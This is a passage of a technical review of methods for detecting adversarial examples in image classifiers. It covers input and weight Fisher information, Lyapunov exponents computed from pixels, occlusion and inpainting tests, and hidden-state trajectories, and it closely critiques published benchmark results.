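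The detectors transferred well between attacks, with no pairing below an AUC of 0.895. The weakest detector was the one trained on the Fisher attack, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this attack explores too few directions to provide varied examples. The AUC for training and testing on the Fisher attack is 0.897 in this table but 0.931 in the earlier one, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This gives a rough idea of how much the results vary, so a lead of one or two hundredths in either table means little.

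All five attacks follow gradients of the network's output, and none is designed to keep the eigenvalues normal. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to keep them normal, and detectors that aren't prepared for this can fail badly. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), a detector's AUC under an attack aimed at it was 0.82 with training against such attacks and 0.01 without it.

### Fisher information of the weights

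Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, use a matrix of the same form as *F*, but take the gradients with respect to the network's weights and biases instead of the input. The matrix describes how much the probabilities for a given input would change if the weights changed slightly. They argue that the weights suit an input poorly when its matrix is large, because the network could still learn much from it. An unusual input should therefore stand out even if small changes to its pixels have little effect.

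In the two-cloud classifier, the logit is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, so its gradient with respect to the input is (*w*₁, *w*₂), the same for every input. Its gradient with respect to the weights and bias, however, is (*x*₁, *x*₂, 1), which gets longer as the input moves away from the origin. The table uses the four inputs from the start of the report, with the origin halfway between the two class centres. The weight score is the trace of the matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries.

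| Input | Input Fisher matrix, top eigenvalue | Weight Fisher matrix, trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image | 3.8 | 0.24 |
| First-class image that an attacker pushed across | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Noise, far out on the second class's side | below 10⁻¹⁵ | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Noise, far out along the boundary | 4.0 | 25 |

The input score hardly separates the ambiguous image from the noise on the boundary, but the weight score is about a hundred times higher for the noise. Neither score detects the confident noise or the attacked image. For two classes, the trace is *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared length of the weight gradient, so here too a confident prediction can make the trace small even for an anomalous input.

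A network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so Martin and Elster use three summaries that can be computed without the whole matrix. The first is the trace, Σ *p*ₖ‖∇ ln *p*ₖ‖², which requires one gradient per class. The second is the quadratic form *v*ᵀ*Fv*, where *v* is the weight change from one training step that treats the predicted label as correct. Half of this value approximates the KL divergence that the step would cause, so the score measures how much the step would change the network's output. The third is the same quadratic form with *v* rescaled to length 1.

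They altered images with a ten-step version of the fast gradient sign method that carries momentum from step to step.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Fruits-360 (116 kinds of fruit and vegetable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before attack | 98.5% | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy after attack | 52.5% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| AUC, trace | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| AUC, quadratic form | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| AUC, rescaled quadratic form | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

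The trace and the rescaled form give similar results because Martin and Elster often reduce many classes to two, the predicted class and everything else. With two classes, the matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue and *v* lies along its eigenvector, so the two scores are equal.

Martin and Elster attribute the weaker result on CIFAR-10 to the harder problem. The strength of the attack may matter just as much. On MNIST, about half of the altered images still got the right label, but the test counted them as adversarial anyway. Many of these had probably moved towards the boundary, where *p*(1 − *p*) is high, without crossing it. On CIFAR-10, nearly every attack succeeded, and some images may have moved so far past the boundary that *p*(1 − *p*) was small again. Kalita and Singh's noise test deteriorated in the same way as attacks grew stronger. Martin and Elster tried only one attack strength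 per dataset, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

They also developed a map that shows how much each pixel contributes to the score. It estimates how much the quadratic form would rise on average if a little random noise were added to that pixel, and a single backward pass computes this for every pixel. On clean images, the map mostly covers the object. On attacked images, it tends to cover only part of it. When an attack made the network classify an aeroplane as a bird, the map highlighted the end of the aeroplane, and when a grape was classified as a banana, it highlighted curved shapes. The highlighted pixels do not match the ones the attacker changed most.

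On MNIST, the maps of attacked images are also much brighter than those of clean ones, but the difference is smaller on CIFAR-10. The evidence is a handful of pictures, with no measure of how often the pattern holds. The map is better suited to helping a person examine an image that a detector has already flagged.

### Work since 2019

Later researchers have mostly used the input Fisher matrix to make networks more robust or to compare them. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wanted to penalize the top eigenvalue in training. To make this computationally feasible, they replaced the input Fisher matrix with the Fisher matrix of the output probabilities, whose trace is Σ 1/*p*ₖ. The resulting penalty does not involve the Jacobian and only discourages confident predictions. They report that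 attacks fooled the retrained networks less often. But lower confidence raises *p*(1 − *p*), so the penalty can reduce the original eigenvalue only if the logits also become less sensitive to the input.

Wei and colleagues use the top eigenvector to generate altered images for adversarial training, and report that this makes networks more robust than existing methods do. Their published algorithm does not include Zhao and colleagues' check that the loss goes up, so some of the altered images may be easier for the network than the originals. Zhang and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks by average eigenvalue. VGG16 had the lowest average and was the hardest to attack. A vision transformer had the second-lowest, 0.61, yet a standard multi-step attack fooled it 97% of the time, more often than it fooled any of the other networks. None of these studies tests the eigenvalues as a detector.

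More detection methods have built on the weight gradients. Some aim to detect improbable inputs. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) compresses the leading eigenvectors of the weight Fisher matrix into an uncertainty score whose memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) starts from a gradient norm rescaled by the Fisher matrix, but replaces the matrix with the identity because inverting it is impractical, which leaves the plain gradient norm. In *GEM-FI* (2026), adding a Fisher term to a classifier's training raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.89 for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images.

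*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) detects attacked images using the intrinsic dimension of a set of gradients, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the set locally. The method estimates this dimension for the last layer's weight gradients on a set of clean images. It then adds the gradient of a new image and flags the image if the estimate leaves its usual range. On CIFAR-10, this caught between 92.7% and 100% of attacked images, depending on the attack.

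Two details make these rates much less impressive. The usual range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of clean images, so about 20% of clean images should fall outside it. The gradients also come from the loss for the true label, which a detector in use would not know. If a network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99 and the true class 0.01, the last layer's gradient is about a hundred times larger with the true label than with the predicted one. Anyone who had the true label could find the successful attacks by comparing it with the prediction.

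Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid this by using the predicted label. They make many small random changes to the trained weights and record how the loss changes on the new input and on a set of trusted images. If the network handles the new input in the normal way, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the losses on some trusted images, so they treat a low correlation as suspicious.

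Keenan and colleagues observe that the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more when the weights change, which supports Martin and Elster's premise. Martin and Elster's score, the trace, roughly measures this variation, but Keenan and colleagues divide it out because it can obscure how closely the losses on different inputs vary together, which is what they want to detect. For a CIFAR-10 network, they drew a two-dimensional map that places images close together if their losses are strongly correlated. The images cluster mainly by class, and within each class the clean images and those altered by a standard multi-step attack form separate groups.

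The map uses correlations among all test images, so attacked images that resemble one another can form a group. A detector that has to judge one image at a time can't use these correlations. Keenan and colleagues designed the method mainly to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a network during training, and they call their evidence on adversarial images preliminary. The method also requires many runs of the network and many gradients, while most detectors that use hidden states need one run.

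Detectors of that kind take little compute and are hard to beat. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tested the knowledge matrix, another matrix computed from a network for each input, which earlier work had proposed for detecting attacks. The values of the last hidden layer did better on all 16 attacks, with an average AUC of 0.92 against 0.80. The knowledge matrix is not a Fisher matrix, but comparing Fisher scores with those values, and with the network's confidence, would be a fair test.

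## Lyapunov exponents computed from the image alone

All the scores described so far require running the network on the input, and most also need gradients. In *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018) proposed a detector that screens an image before it reaches the network. It computes Lyapunov exponents from the sequence of pixels in the image, whereas the exponents in earlier sections describe how a change grows from layer to layer. Prabhu and colleagues found the method by accident while looking for signs of attack in readings from phone motion sensors. They present it as worth studying but do not claim that it is a foolproof filter.

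### Treating an image as a time series

Scientists often have a recording of a system but not the rule that produced it, so they can't calculate its Jacobian. They can still estimate the Jacobian from moments when the recording nearly repeats itself. If a recording of the doubling system passes through 0.37 at one time and 0.38 at another, the next two values are twice as far apart, and scientists can calculate the exponent from that growth.

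To apply this to a 28-by-28-pixel image, Prabhu and colleagues read it row by row, like a page of text. This gives a sequence of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, in which position plays the part of time. They then use nolds, a Python library for analysing time series, which estimates the exponents as follows:

1. Treat every run of ten consecutive pixels as a window.
2. For each window, find at least eight others that closely match it. The distance between two windows is the largest difference between corresponding pixels.
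3. Keep only the first, fourth, seventh and tenth pixels of each window, so that four numbers describe it.
4. Fit a 4-by-4 matrix that turns the differences between the window and its matches into the differences three pixels further along. This matrix is the estimated Jacobian at that point.
5. Multiply the matrices along the sequence. At each step, a QR decomposition separates rotation from stretching and gives four growth factors, one for each of four perpendicular directions.
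6. Average the logarithms of each factor and divide by three, because each step covers three pixels. The result is four exponents for the image.

Moving three pixels along keeps three of the four numbers and adds a new one, so the fit amounts to predicting one pixel from four earlier ones. The exponents therefore reflect whether similar stretches of the image continue in similar ways. If two windows differ by at most 0.01 but the pixels that follow differ by 0.05, this counts as fivefold growth. Faint noise on a plain background can produce such growth, because the noise in each pixel is unrelated to the noise in earlier pixels.

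The order of the pixels in the sequence is arbitrary. Vertically adjacent pixels end up 28 places apart when the image is read row by row, and reading it column by column would probably give different exponents.

### First results on handwritten digits

Prabhu and colleagues took ten MNIST digits, one from each class, and used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which finds small changes by optimization, to push each digit towards each of the ten classes. Clean digits tended to have negative exponents, and attacked ones positive exponents. Of the 100 attacked images, only those targeted at the digit's own class fell among the clean images on a plot of the first two exponents. The attack had shifted every pixel in these images by the same small amount. Such a shift cancels out when one window is subtracted from another, so it can't affect the exponents.

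They then trained an isolation forest, a model that flags outliers, on the exponents of 200 clean images. It rejected all the attacked images, apparently not counting those whose target was their own class. It also rejected 16.5% of 200 other clean images. When attacks are rare, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber detections.

The next table gives the share of attacked images that the forest rejected when Prabhu and colleagues tried untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong label.

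| Attack | Two exponents | Four exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool (steps towards the nearest boundary) | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0% | 100% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0% | 80% |
| JSMA (changes a few influential pixels) | 3% | 4% |

Images made with JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map attack, almost always evaded the detector. They triggered it less often than clean digits had in the first experiment. Prabhu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on clean images and four of the attacks, then tested it on the fifth. The AUC was 0.61 when JSMA was the held-out attack and between 0.97 and 1.0 for each of the others.

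Ordinary noise also changes the exponents. Prabhu and colleagues added seven kinds of noise to a clean digit, and Gaussian noise whose strength varied from pixel to pixel had the clearest effect. They report that the forest could still distinguish attacked images from images with random noise of the same size, which suggests that the exponents reflect more than the amount of noise. However, they give no detection rates for this test.

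### Twelve attacks on three datasets

Pedraza, Déniz and Bueno (2020), in *Approaching Adversarial Example Classification with Chaos Theory*, tested the idea more widely, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. They attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, with twelve methods. They then trained a support vector machine to separate clean from attacked images using each image's four exponents, a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

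On MNIST, accuracy closely followed the number of pixels that an attack changed.

| Attack | Pixels changed, out of 784 | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps (PGD) | 784 | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 658 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump (needs only the network's answers) | 632 | 99.5% |
| Small shifts and rotations | 334 | 80% |
| Elastic-net (favours changing few pixels) | 110 | 74% |
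| Sparse descent | 20 | 63% |
| JSMA | 18 | 62% |

JSMA uses the network's Jacobian to choose the pixels that most influence the answer, so it is closely tied to the network's sensitivity. Yet it was the hardest attack to detect. JSMA changes only a few pixels, which could explain why a detector of noise spread across the image would miss it, but is no particular reason for a detector that measured sensitivity to do so.

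Detection was much worse on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was below 60% for seven of the twelve attacks. Pedraza, Déniz and Bueno point out that photographs have less uniform backgrounds than digits, so added noise is less conspicuous. The exception was the attack that shifts and rotates the image, which they detected 99% of the time. Rotating a photograph can leave blank corners and blur fine detail, and those side effects may have changed the exponents. If so, the detector would also flag harmless photographs that had been straightened.

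### Equalization and added noise

Pedraza, Déniz and Bueno tested whether six kinds of ordinary image processing would disrupt detection. Histogram equalization, which spreads brightness values more evenly to raise contrast, reduced detection accuracy on the Carlini–Wagner attack from 100% to 54.71%, barely better than guessing. (Their text gives 57.71%, but two of their tables give 54.71%.) A version that adjusts contrast region by region reduced it to 84.85%. This would help an attacker only if the equalized image still fooled the network, and they do not report whether it did.

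Other kinds of processing also appear to help detection, but probably because of a flaw in the test. When Pedraza, Déniz and Bueno added Gaussian noise of varying strength to MNIST images, accuracy rose to 100% for every attack, including JSMA. JSMA's 18 changed pixels would have been hard to detect so reliably if the clean images had received the same noise. More likely, only the attacked images had added noise, and the support vector machine was detecting that noise. The researchers write that they processed both groups, but elsewhere they describe these results as accuracy when the adversarial images are processed.

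### Adding the entropy of the image

Lyapunov exponents are mathematically related to entropy, so Pedraza, Déniz and Bueno added the entropy of the image as a fifth feature. The entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness *i*. An image in one shade has an entropy of 0, and one that uses 256 shades equally has an entropy of 8 bits.

They report that adding entropy raised mean accuracy across all attacks and kinds of processing from 91% to 93% on MNIST, from 81% to 86% on Fashion-MNIST and from 69% to 74% on CIFAR-10. Averaging their detailed results gives the same figures for MNIST, but a drop from 89% to 85% on Fashion-MNIST and from 80% to 72% on CIFAR-10. Differences in how they processed the clean images might explain the drop.

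The unprocessed images avoid this problem. Averaged over the twelve attacks, the detailed results for them are as follows.

| Dataset | Four exponents | Entropy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85% | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | 65% | 59% | 70% |

Adding entropy helps here, by four to six percentage points. But on MNIST, a single threshold on entropy did slightly better than the four exponents. This entropy depends only on how often each shade occurs, so shuffling an image's pixels leaves it unchanged. Lyapunov exponents are mathematically linked to a different entropy, which measures how unpredictable a trajectory is and does depend on order. Most of the detector's success on digits therefore doesn't require dynamics. The exponents add more on the other two datasets, where clean images already contain many shades.

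The entropy values also suggest that some of the detected changes were too small to be preserved in an ordinary image file. Pedraza, Déniz and Bueno say their images have 256 brightness levels, which limits entropy to 8 bits. But the MNIST images from two of the attacks average 8.19 and 8.99 bits before any processing, so they must contain values between those levels. Saving such an image in a standard 8-bit format would round the values and erase any change smaller than half a level. Rounding every image before computing the scores would show how much of the detection depends on these changes.

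### What the exponents leave out

Whether an image is adversarial depends on the network that classifies it. Suppose an altered image of a 9 fools one network but a second network labels it correctly. The exponents computed from its pixels are the same for both networks, so a detector based on them gives the same result for both. Such a detector cannot measure sensitivity either, since retraining the network could change its Jacobian without changing the image's exponents.

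Because the filter uses only the image, it works with any classifier, even one whose weights are secret. It may be useful against attacks that cover a plain background with noise. But most JSMA images passed the filter even though they weren't designed to evade it, and an attacker who knew about the filter could choose an attack that changes few pixels.

Kent objects that an adversarial input isn't necessarily a better starting point for further attack. This objection applies most directly to the network's Lyapunov exponents. Prabhu and colleagues' exponents don't measure the effect of a further attack, so they can detect an attacked image whether or not it is a good starting point for another.

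Kent also argues that an exponent means little for a single input, because it describes how that input separates from similar inputs. A related objection applies to the pixel method. The neighbours it compares are other parts of the same image, so its exponents contain no information about how the network treats similar images.

Pedraza, Déniz and Bueno acknowledge that they analysed the input image, not the network. They suggest that future research apply chaos theory to the network's internal representations, which is what computing Lyapunov exponents from layer to layer does.

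In *Leveraging AutoEncoders and chaos theory to improve adversarial example detection*, Pedraza, Déniz and colleagues (2024) added Lyapunov exponents to the loss function used to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. They report that detection generally improved across a wide variety of attacks. Since entropy alone matched the exponents on MNIST, it would be useful to compare this autoencoder with one trained using entropy instead of the exponents.

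## Detectors that disturb the input or follow its path through the layers

Some detectors use ideas from dynamics without computing a Lyapunov exponent. One approach disturbs an image, for example by covering part of it, and checks whether the network's answer changes. Another records the network's hidden states as it processes an image and compares them with those for ordinary images. Both approaches depend on the network as well as the image, unlike exponents computed from pixels alone.

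### Masking and repairing an image

Long, Lin and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, repeatedly damage an image, repair it and measure how far it drifts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, treating the predicted label as correct.
2. Blank out the 3% of pixels with the lowest gradients, where extra brightness would most strengthen the prediction. In a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 31 of 1,024 pixels.
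3. Fill the gaps with an inpainting model, a separate network that predicts missing parts of a picture from the rest.
4. Measure how far the pixels and the logits have moved from their original values, both for the repaired image and for the inpainting model's full redrawing of it.
5. Start again from the repaired image, for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Feed all the distances to a logistic regression, which outputs the score.

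Long and colleagues tested the detector with LeNet on MNIST and with VGG19 and ResNet50 on the two CIFAR datasets. They kept only attacks that made the network misclassify the image. The normal images included copies with random noise as strong as the attack, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting noise. The mean AUCs were 99.83% on MNIST, 97.81% on CIFAR-10 and 94.47% on CIFAR-100. The table shows the results for each attack, averaged over the two networks for CIFAR.

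| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 100.0% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Repeated gradient steps (PGD) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.1% | 97.7% | 93.1% |
| DeepFool | 99.9% | 95.6% | 87.2% |
| Square (random search, no gradients) | 100.0% | 96.5% | 90.4% |
| AutoAttack (several attacks combined) | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

On the CIFAR datasets, the detector did worst on DeepFool, which stops almost as soon as the label changes, and best on PGD and AutoAttack, which usually push the input further. A rule that flags high FTLEs is worse at detecting attacks that push further, because sensitivity falls again beyond the decision boundary.

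Long and colleagues also tested the pixel distances and the logit distances separately. Pixel distances worked better against the fast gradient sign method, and logit distances worked better against the other five attacks. The difference mattered more when they trained the logistic regression only on the fast gradient sign method and tested it on the other attacks, using VGG19 on CIFAR-10. The average AUC was 91.1% with logit distances, 73.7% with pixel distances and 88.6% with both, so adding pixel distances to logit distances made the detector worse at recognizing unfamiliar attacks. Pixel distances alone were barely better than chance on DeepFool, with an AUC of 54.6%.

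In another test, they varied the share of masked pixels. As the share grew, the AUC rose and then fell for four attacks but hardly changed for PGD and AutoAttack. They chose the 3% share based on these same six attacks, so the main reported figures may be slightly optimistic. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

### What the stability proof assumes

Long and colleagues claim that their method has a theoretical basis that earlier disturbance tests lack. They treat an attack as a dynamical system in which the image *x* is the state and the attack steps are time. They then add a control term, *u*:

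rate of change of *x* = *α*∇*J*(*x*, *y*ₚ) + *u*.

*J* is the training loss, *y*ₚ is the predicted label and *α* is the step size. The measure of stability is the squared distance from the starting image, *V* = (*x* − *x*₀)². In Lyapunov's theory, the starting point is stable if *V* never increases. Setting *u* = −*α*∇*J*(*x*, *y*ₚ) guarantees this because it cancels the other term and stops the image from moving.

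The stability of normal images therefore follows from how Long and colleagues define *u* and is not a finding about images or networks. The same definition would also keep an attacked image still. To make attacked images move, they assume that the control term uses the original, correct label *y*₀ while the attack term uses the wrong label *y*ₚ. Their justification is that the control term treats adversarial noise as ordinary random noise. But a real detector doesn't have the correct label, and if it did, it could just compare that label with the prediction.

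Even with this assumption, the equation does not show that attacked images diverge. The loss for a label is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the difference between the two losses is the difference between two logits:

*J*(*x*, *y*ₚ) − *J*(*x*, *y*₀) = *z*₀ − *z*ₚ.

The attacked image therefore moves in the direction that raises the correct class's logit relative to the wrong one. If it moves far enough to recover the correct label, the two terms cancel and it stops.

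The working detector has no control term. A clean image stays unchanged only if the inpainting model reproduces the hidden pixels, which depends on how predictable they are from the rest of the picture. The proof does not cover this. A simpler explanation for the good results is that inpainting, like blurring, removes part of the attacker's pattern. In a test with VGG19 on CIFAR-10, attacked images drifted further than clean or noisy ones in both pixels and logits, which supports the method but not the Lyapunov argument.

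### Covering part of the image

Li and colleagues disturb the image more simply, by sliding a dark square across it. They compute the entropy of the output probabilities at each position and average it over all positions to get the score. For ten classes, the score ranges from 0 to 3.32 bits. The default threshold of 0.1 bits is strict. If only two classes share the probability, an image exceeds the threshold when the leading class falls below about 98.7%.

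The score measures how uncertain the network is on average, although Li and colleagues present it as a measure of how much confidence fluctuates. An image that gets 60% for one class and 40% for another at every position scores 0.97 bits, even though the probabilities never change. If the prediction instead switches between "cat" and "dog", each with full confidence, the score is 0. The entropy of the network's prediction on the uncovered image would be a natural baseline, but they do not report how well it detects attacks.

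The next table shows results for a square of 7 by 7 pixels and a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy. The false alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Attack | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
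| One-pixel attack | 77% | 30% | 73.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

Across all ten attacks tested, the detector's mean accuracy was 81%, where guessing would give 50%, and it flagged about a quarter of clean images. Even these figures overstate the detector's performance, because Li and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack. Squares of 3 by 3 and 9 by 9 pixels gave mean accuracies of about 79%.

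Adversarial images were thus less stable than clean ones on average, but the difference was much less clear for attacks that take repeated gradient steps. The entropies of images from PGD and the closely related basic iterative method largely overlapped with those of clean images. Long and colleagues, by contrast, detected PGD almost perfectly, perhaps partly because they measured changes in the logits. Suppose there are two classes, and covering part of an attacked image halves the gap between their logits from 20 to 10. That is a large change in the logits, but the leading class still has a probability of 99.995%, and the entropy is only 0.0007 bits.

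The occlusion test also needs an accurate classifier. With a ResNet-18 that was only 80.8% accurate, mean detection accuracy fell to 65%, because clean images also received uncertain predictions. A ResNet-50 of similar accuracy reached 70%, and VGG-11 reached 73% with far fewer layers. Depth is therefore probably not the cause of the improvement, although Li and colleagues conclude from the ResNet-50 result that deeper networks help.

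They also compare their method with adversarial training, reporting success rates of 76% and about 47% against PGD. The 76% is the accuracy of deciding whether an image has been attacked, while the 47% is the rate at which a network resists attacks. Random guessing would score 50% on the detection task, so the comparison is little evidence of which defence is better.

Harmless processing can cause the same instability as an attack. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) cropped each image in three ways and passed the crops through eight models that recognize faked pictures. Together, the 24 resulting features identified attacked images well. But resaving genuine images as JPEGs produced a similar pattern, and the method failed under realistic conditions. Many websites recompress uploaded pictures, so such a detector could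 flag large numbers of ordinary images.

### Distances to class reference points

An attacked image's hidden states start out resembling those of one class, but the network ends up labelling it as another, so the hidden states should depart from the usual path at some layer. Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial examples detection in features distance spaces*, looked for this departure in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged the output of each of the network's 16 residual blocks over positions in the image, and at each block they chose a reference point for each of the 1,000 classes. They then measured the distances from the image's averaged output to the 1,000 reference points at each block. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, turned the 16 sets of distances into a score.

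Carrara and colleagues compared two reference points for each class. The centroid is the average hidden state of the class, and the medoid is the hidden state of a training image that has the smallest total distance to the others in the class. With medoids and cosine similarity, the LSTM reached an AUC of 0.988 over all the attacked images, compared with 0.936 for the best centroid version.

The AUC was at least 0.996 for the fast gradient sign method and its three multi-step variants, but 0.854 for the optimization attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which makes smaller changes. This weaker result has little effect on the overall figure because only 6% of the attacked test images came from that attack. The gradient attacks were also unusually strong, with max-norm budgets from 20/255 to 80/255, compared with the 8/255 common in later work.

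Reading the blocks in order seemed to help. A detector that used the same medoids and similarity measure but took all 16,000 distances at once had an AUC of only 0.551 on the optimization attack. But it had four times as many parameters and only 700 clean images to train on, so overfitting could explain the difference. Carrara and colleagues did not test the last block alone, so their results don't show how much the earlier blocks contribute. They tested only attackers who did not know about the detector.

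Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, use a simpler rule. They measure the cosine similarity between an image's hidden states and the average path of each class, and flag the image if the highest similarity is below a threshold. The rule needs no training on attacks, although they used attacked images to set the threshold. On CIFAR-10, it caught 80.28% of attacked images with a ResNet-20 and had an accuracy of 82.8% with a ResNet-18.

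Sun and colleagues then relabelled every flagged image by its nearest class centre in the middle layers. On the ResNet-18, this recovered the right label for 46.1% of attacked images, compared with 4.9% for the network itself, so the original class can often still be identified from the middle layers. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.2% to 80.0%. Only flagged images receive new labels, so the detector must have wrongly flagged at least 12% of clean images.

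### Following the corrections in a residual network

Each block of a residual network adds a correction to the hidden state, and these corrections are the steps along the input's path. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) describes each step with two numbers: the average squared value of the correction's entries, and the cosine of the angle between the correction and a vector of ones. The cosine equals the mean of the entries divided by their root mean square. A network with 16 blocks gives 32 numbers, which a random forest trained on clean and attacked images uses to classify the input as clean or attacked.

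These features take much less computation than distances to 1,000 classes, but they discard nearly all information about direction. Two corrections that push an image towards different classes can have the same size and mean.

Karkar and colleagues also changed how the classifier is trained. Their short-path training minimizes the total squared length of the corrections plus *λ* times the usual loss, and *λ* grows as long as the loss is above zero. The network learns to separate the classes while moving the training images as little as possible. This raised its accuracy from 92.5% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to 77.2% on CIFAR-100.

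The method's theory comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Under ideal conditions, short-path training limits how much the corrections can differ between two nearby ordinary images. For inputs outside the training distribution, the limit loosens with distance from the data. A looser limit allows the corrections for attacked images to differ more, but doesn't guarantee that they will. An attack that changes an image only slightly also stays close to the data, where the limit has loosened little. The proof also assumes that the data fill a convex region without gaps, and photographs don't.

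The experiments used a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, a ResNeXt50 on CIFAR-100 and a WideResNet on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Half of the test images were attacked, so guessing would be 50% accurate. For CIFAR-10, the table compares a random forest trained on the attack it was tested on with one trained only on the fast gradient method.

| Attack | Same attack, ordinary network | Same attack, short-path network | New attack, ordinary network | New attack, short-path network |
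|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 97.1% | 98.7% | – | – |
| Auto-PGD | 94.1% | 97.5% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 97.5% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| AutoAttack | 88.9% | 94.1% | 85.1% | 84.2% |
| DeepFool | 100.0% | 99.8% | 91.0% | 75.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.0% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 75.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.9% | 99.9% | 93.0% | 76.8% |
| Boundary attack | 96.6% | 97.0% | 90.9% | 75.0% |

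On the ordinary network, the detector recognized every new attack fairly well. Short-path training improved detection of familiar attacks and of close relatives of the fast gradient method, but it lowered detection accuracy on the last four attacks by 15 to 18 points. Karkar and colleagues attribute this drop to less varied features during training, which make the random forest generalize poorly to other attacks. Someone who doesn't know which attack to expect would do better with the ordinary network.

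Results on the other datasets were more mixed. With familiar attacks, accuracy on ordinary networks ranged from 84.9% to 99.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 81.4% to 95.4% on TinyImageNet. With new attacks, it ranged from 73.3% to 95.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 77.0% to 94.7% on TinyImageNet.

The low scores for familiar AutoAttack images are probably an artefact of the test. AutoAttack normally leaves an image unchanged if the network already misclassifies it, but Karkar and colleagues counted every image in the attacked set as adversarial. The CIFAR-100 network misclassifies 25.6% of images, so that share of the attacked set would be identical to the originals. A detector can't tell identical images apart, so its highest possible accuracy would be about 87.2%. Their detector reached 84.9%, and it caught all the AutoAttack images that fooled the network. New attacks on CIFAR-100 were a real weakness,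 however. After training on the fast gradient method, the detector missed about a quarter of the successful attacks by AutoAttack, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump.

Karkar and colleagues also tried to evade their detector. One attacker could see only whether the detector flagged an image, and tried to alter 1,700 flagged images until they were no longer flagged. This worked for 16.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 6.8% on the short-path network. Another attacker, who knew which features the detector used, succeeded with 14% on the short-path network. These figures are encouraging, but the search was limited to 50 rounds. The detector is also a random forest, which has no gradient for an attacker to follow, and Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for random forests could do better.

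### Whether the order of the layers matters

A detector gets more information from many layers than from one, whether or not the layers behave like a trajectory. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Representation Trajectories Matters*. They trained a small network to predict each hidden state from the one before, after subtracting the average path of the image's class. In all 16 comparisons, the prediction was better when the earlier state came from the same image than when it came from another, so an image's path has some continuity beyond the average path of its class.

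But predicting backwards, from later layers to earlier ones, was easier than predicting forwards, and the results held up when the layers were put in a different fixed order. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that depth should not be treated as physical time. For detection, the dynamical view may be most useful as a reason to compare layers.

Their own detector adds up the prediction errors along the path and combines them with a score from the last hidden state. They tested it on improbable inputs, not on attacks, and it reduced false alarms in 131 of 152 comparisons. When the original score already used several layers, it helped in only 106, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from looking at more layers.

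Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured where in the network an attack takes effect. They compared each clean image with an altered copy and calculated the factor by which the mean squared difference between the two images' hidden states grew from one layer to the next. They set a limit on this growth factor for each transition between layers, based on harmless changes to images. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more transitions, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest growth factor accounted for 70% of the sum of the growth factors.

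Squaring the differences makes the growth look more concentrated than it is. If three transitions preserve the length of a change and a fourth triples it, the squared growth factors are 1, 1, 1 and 9, and the largest makes up 75% of the total. Still, the result agrees with Rothauge and colleagues' finding that adversarial changes in residual networks grew abruptly near the end.

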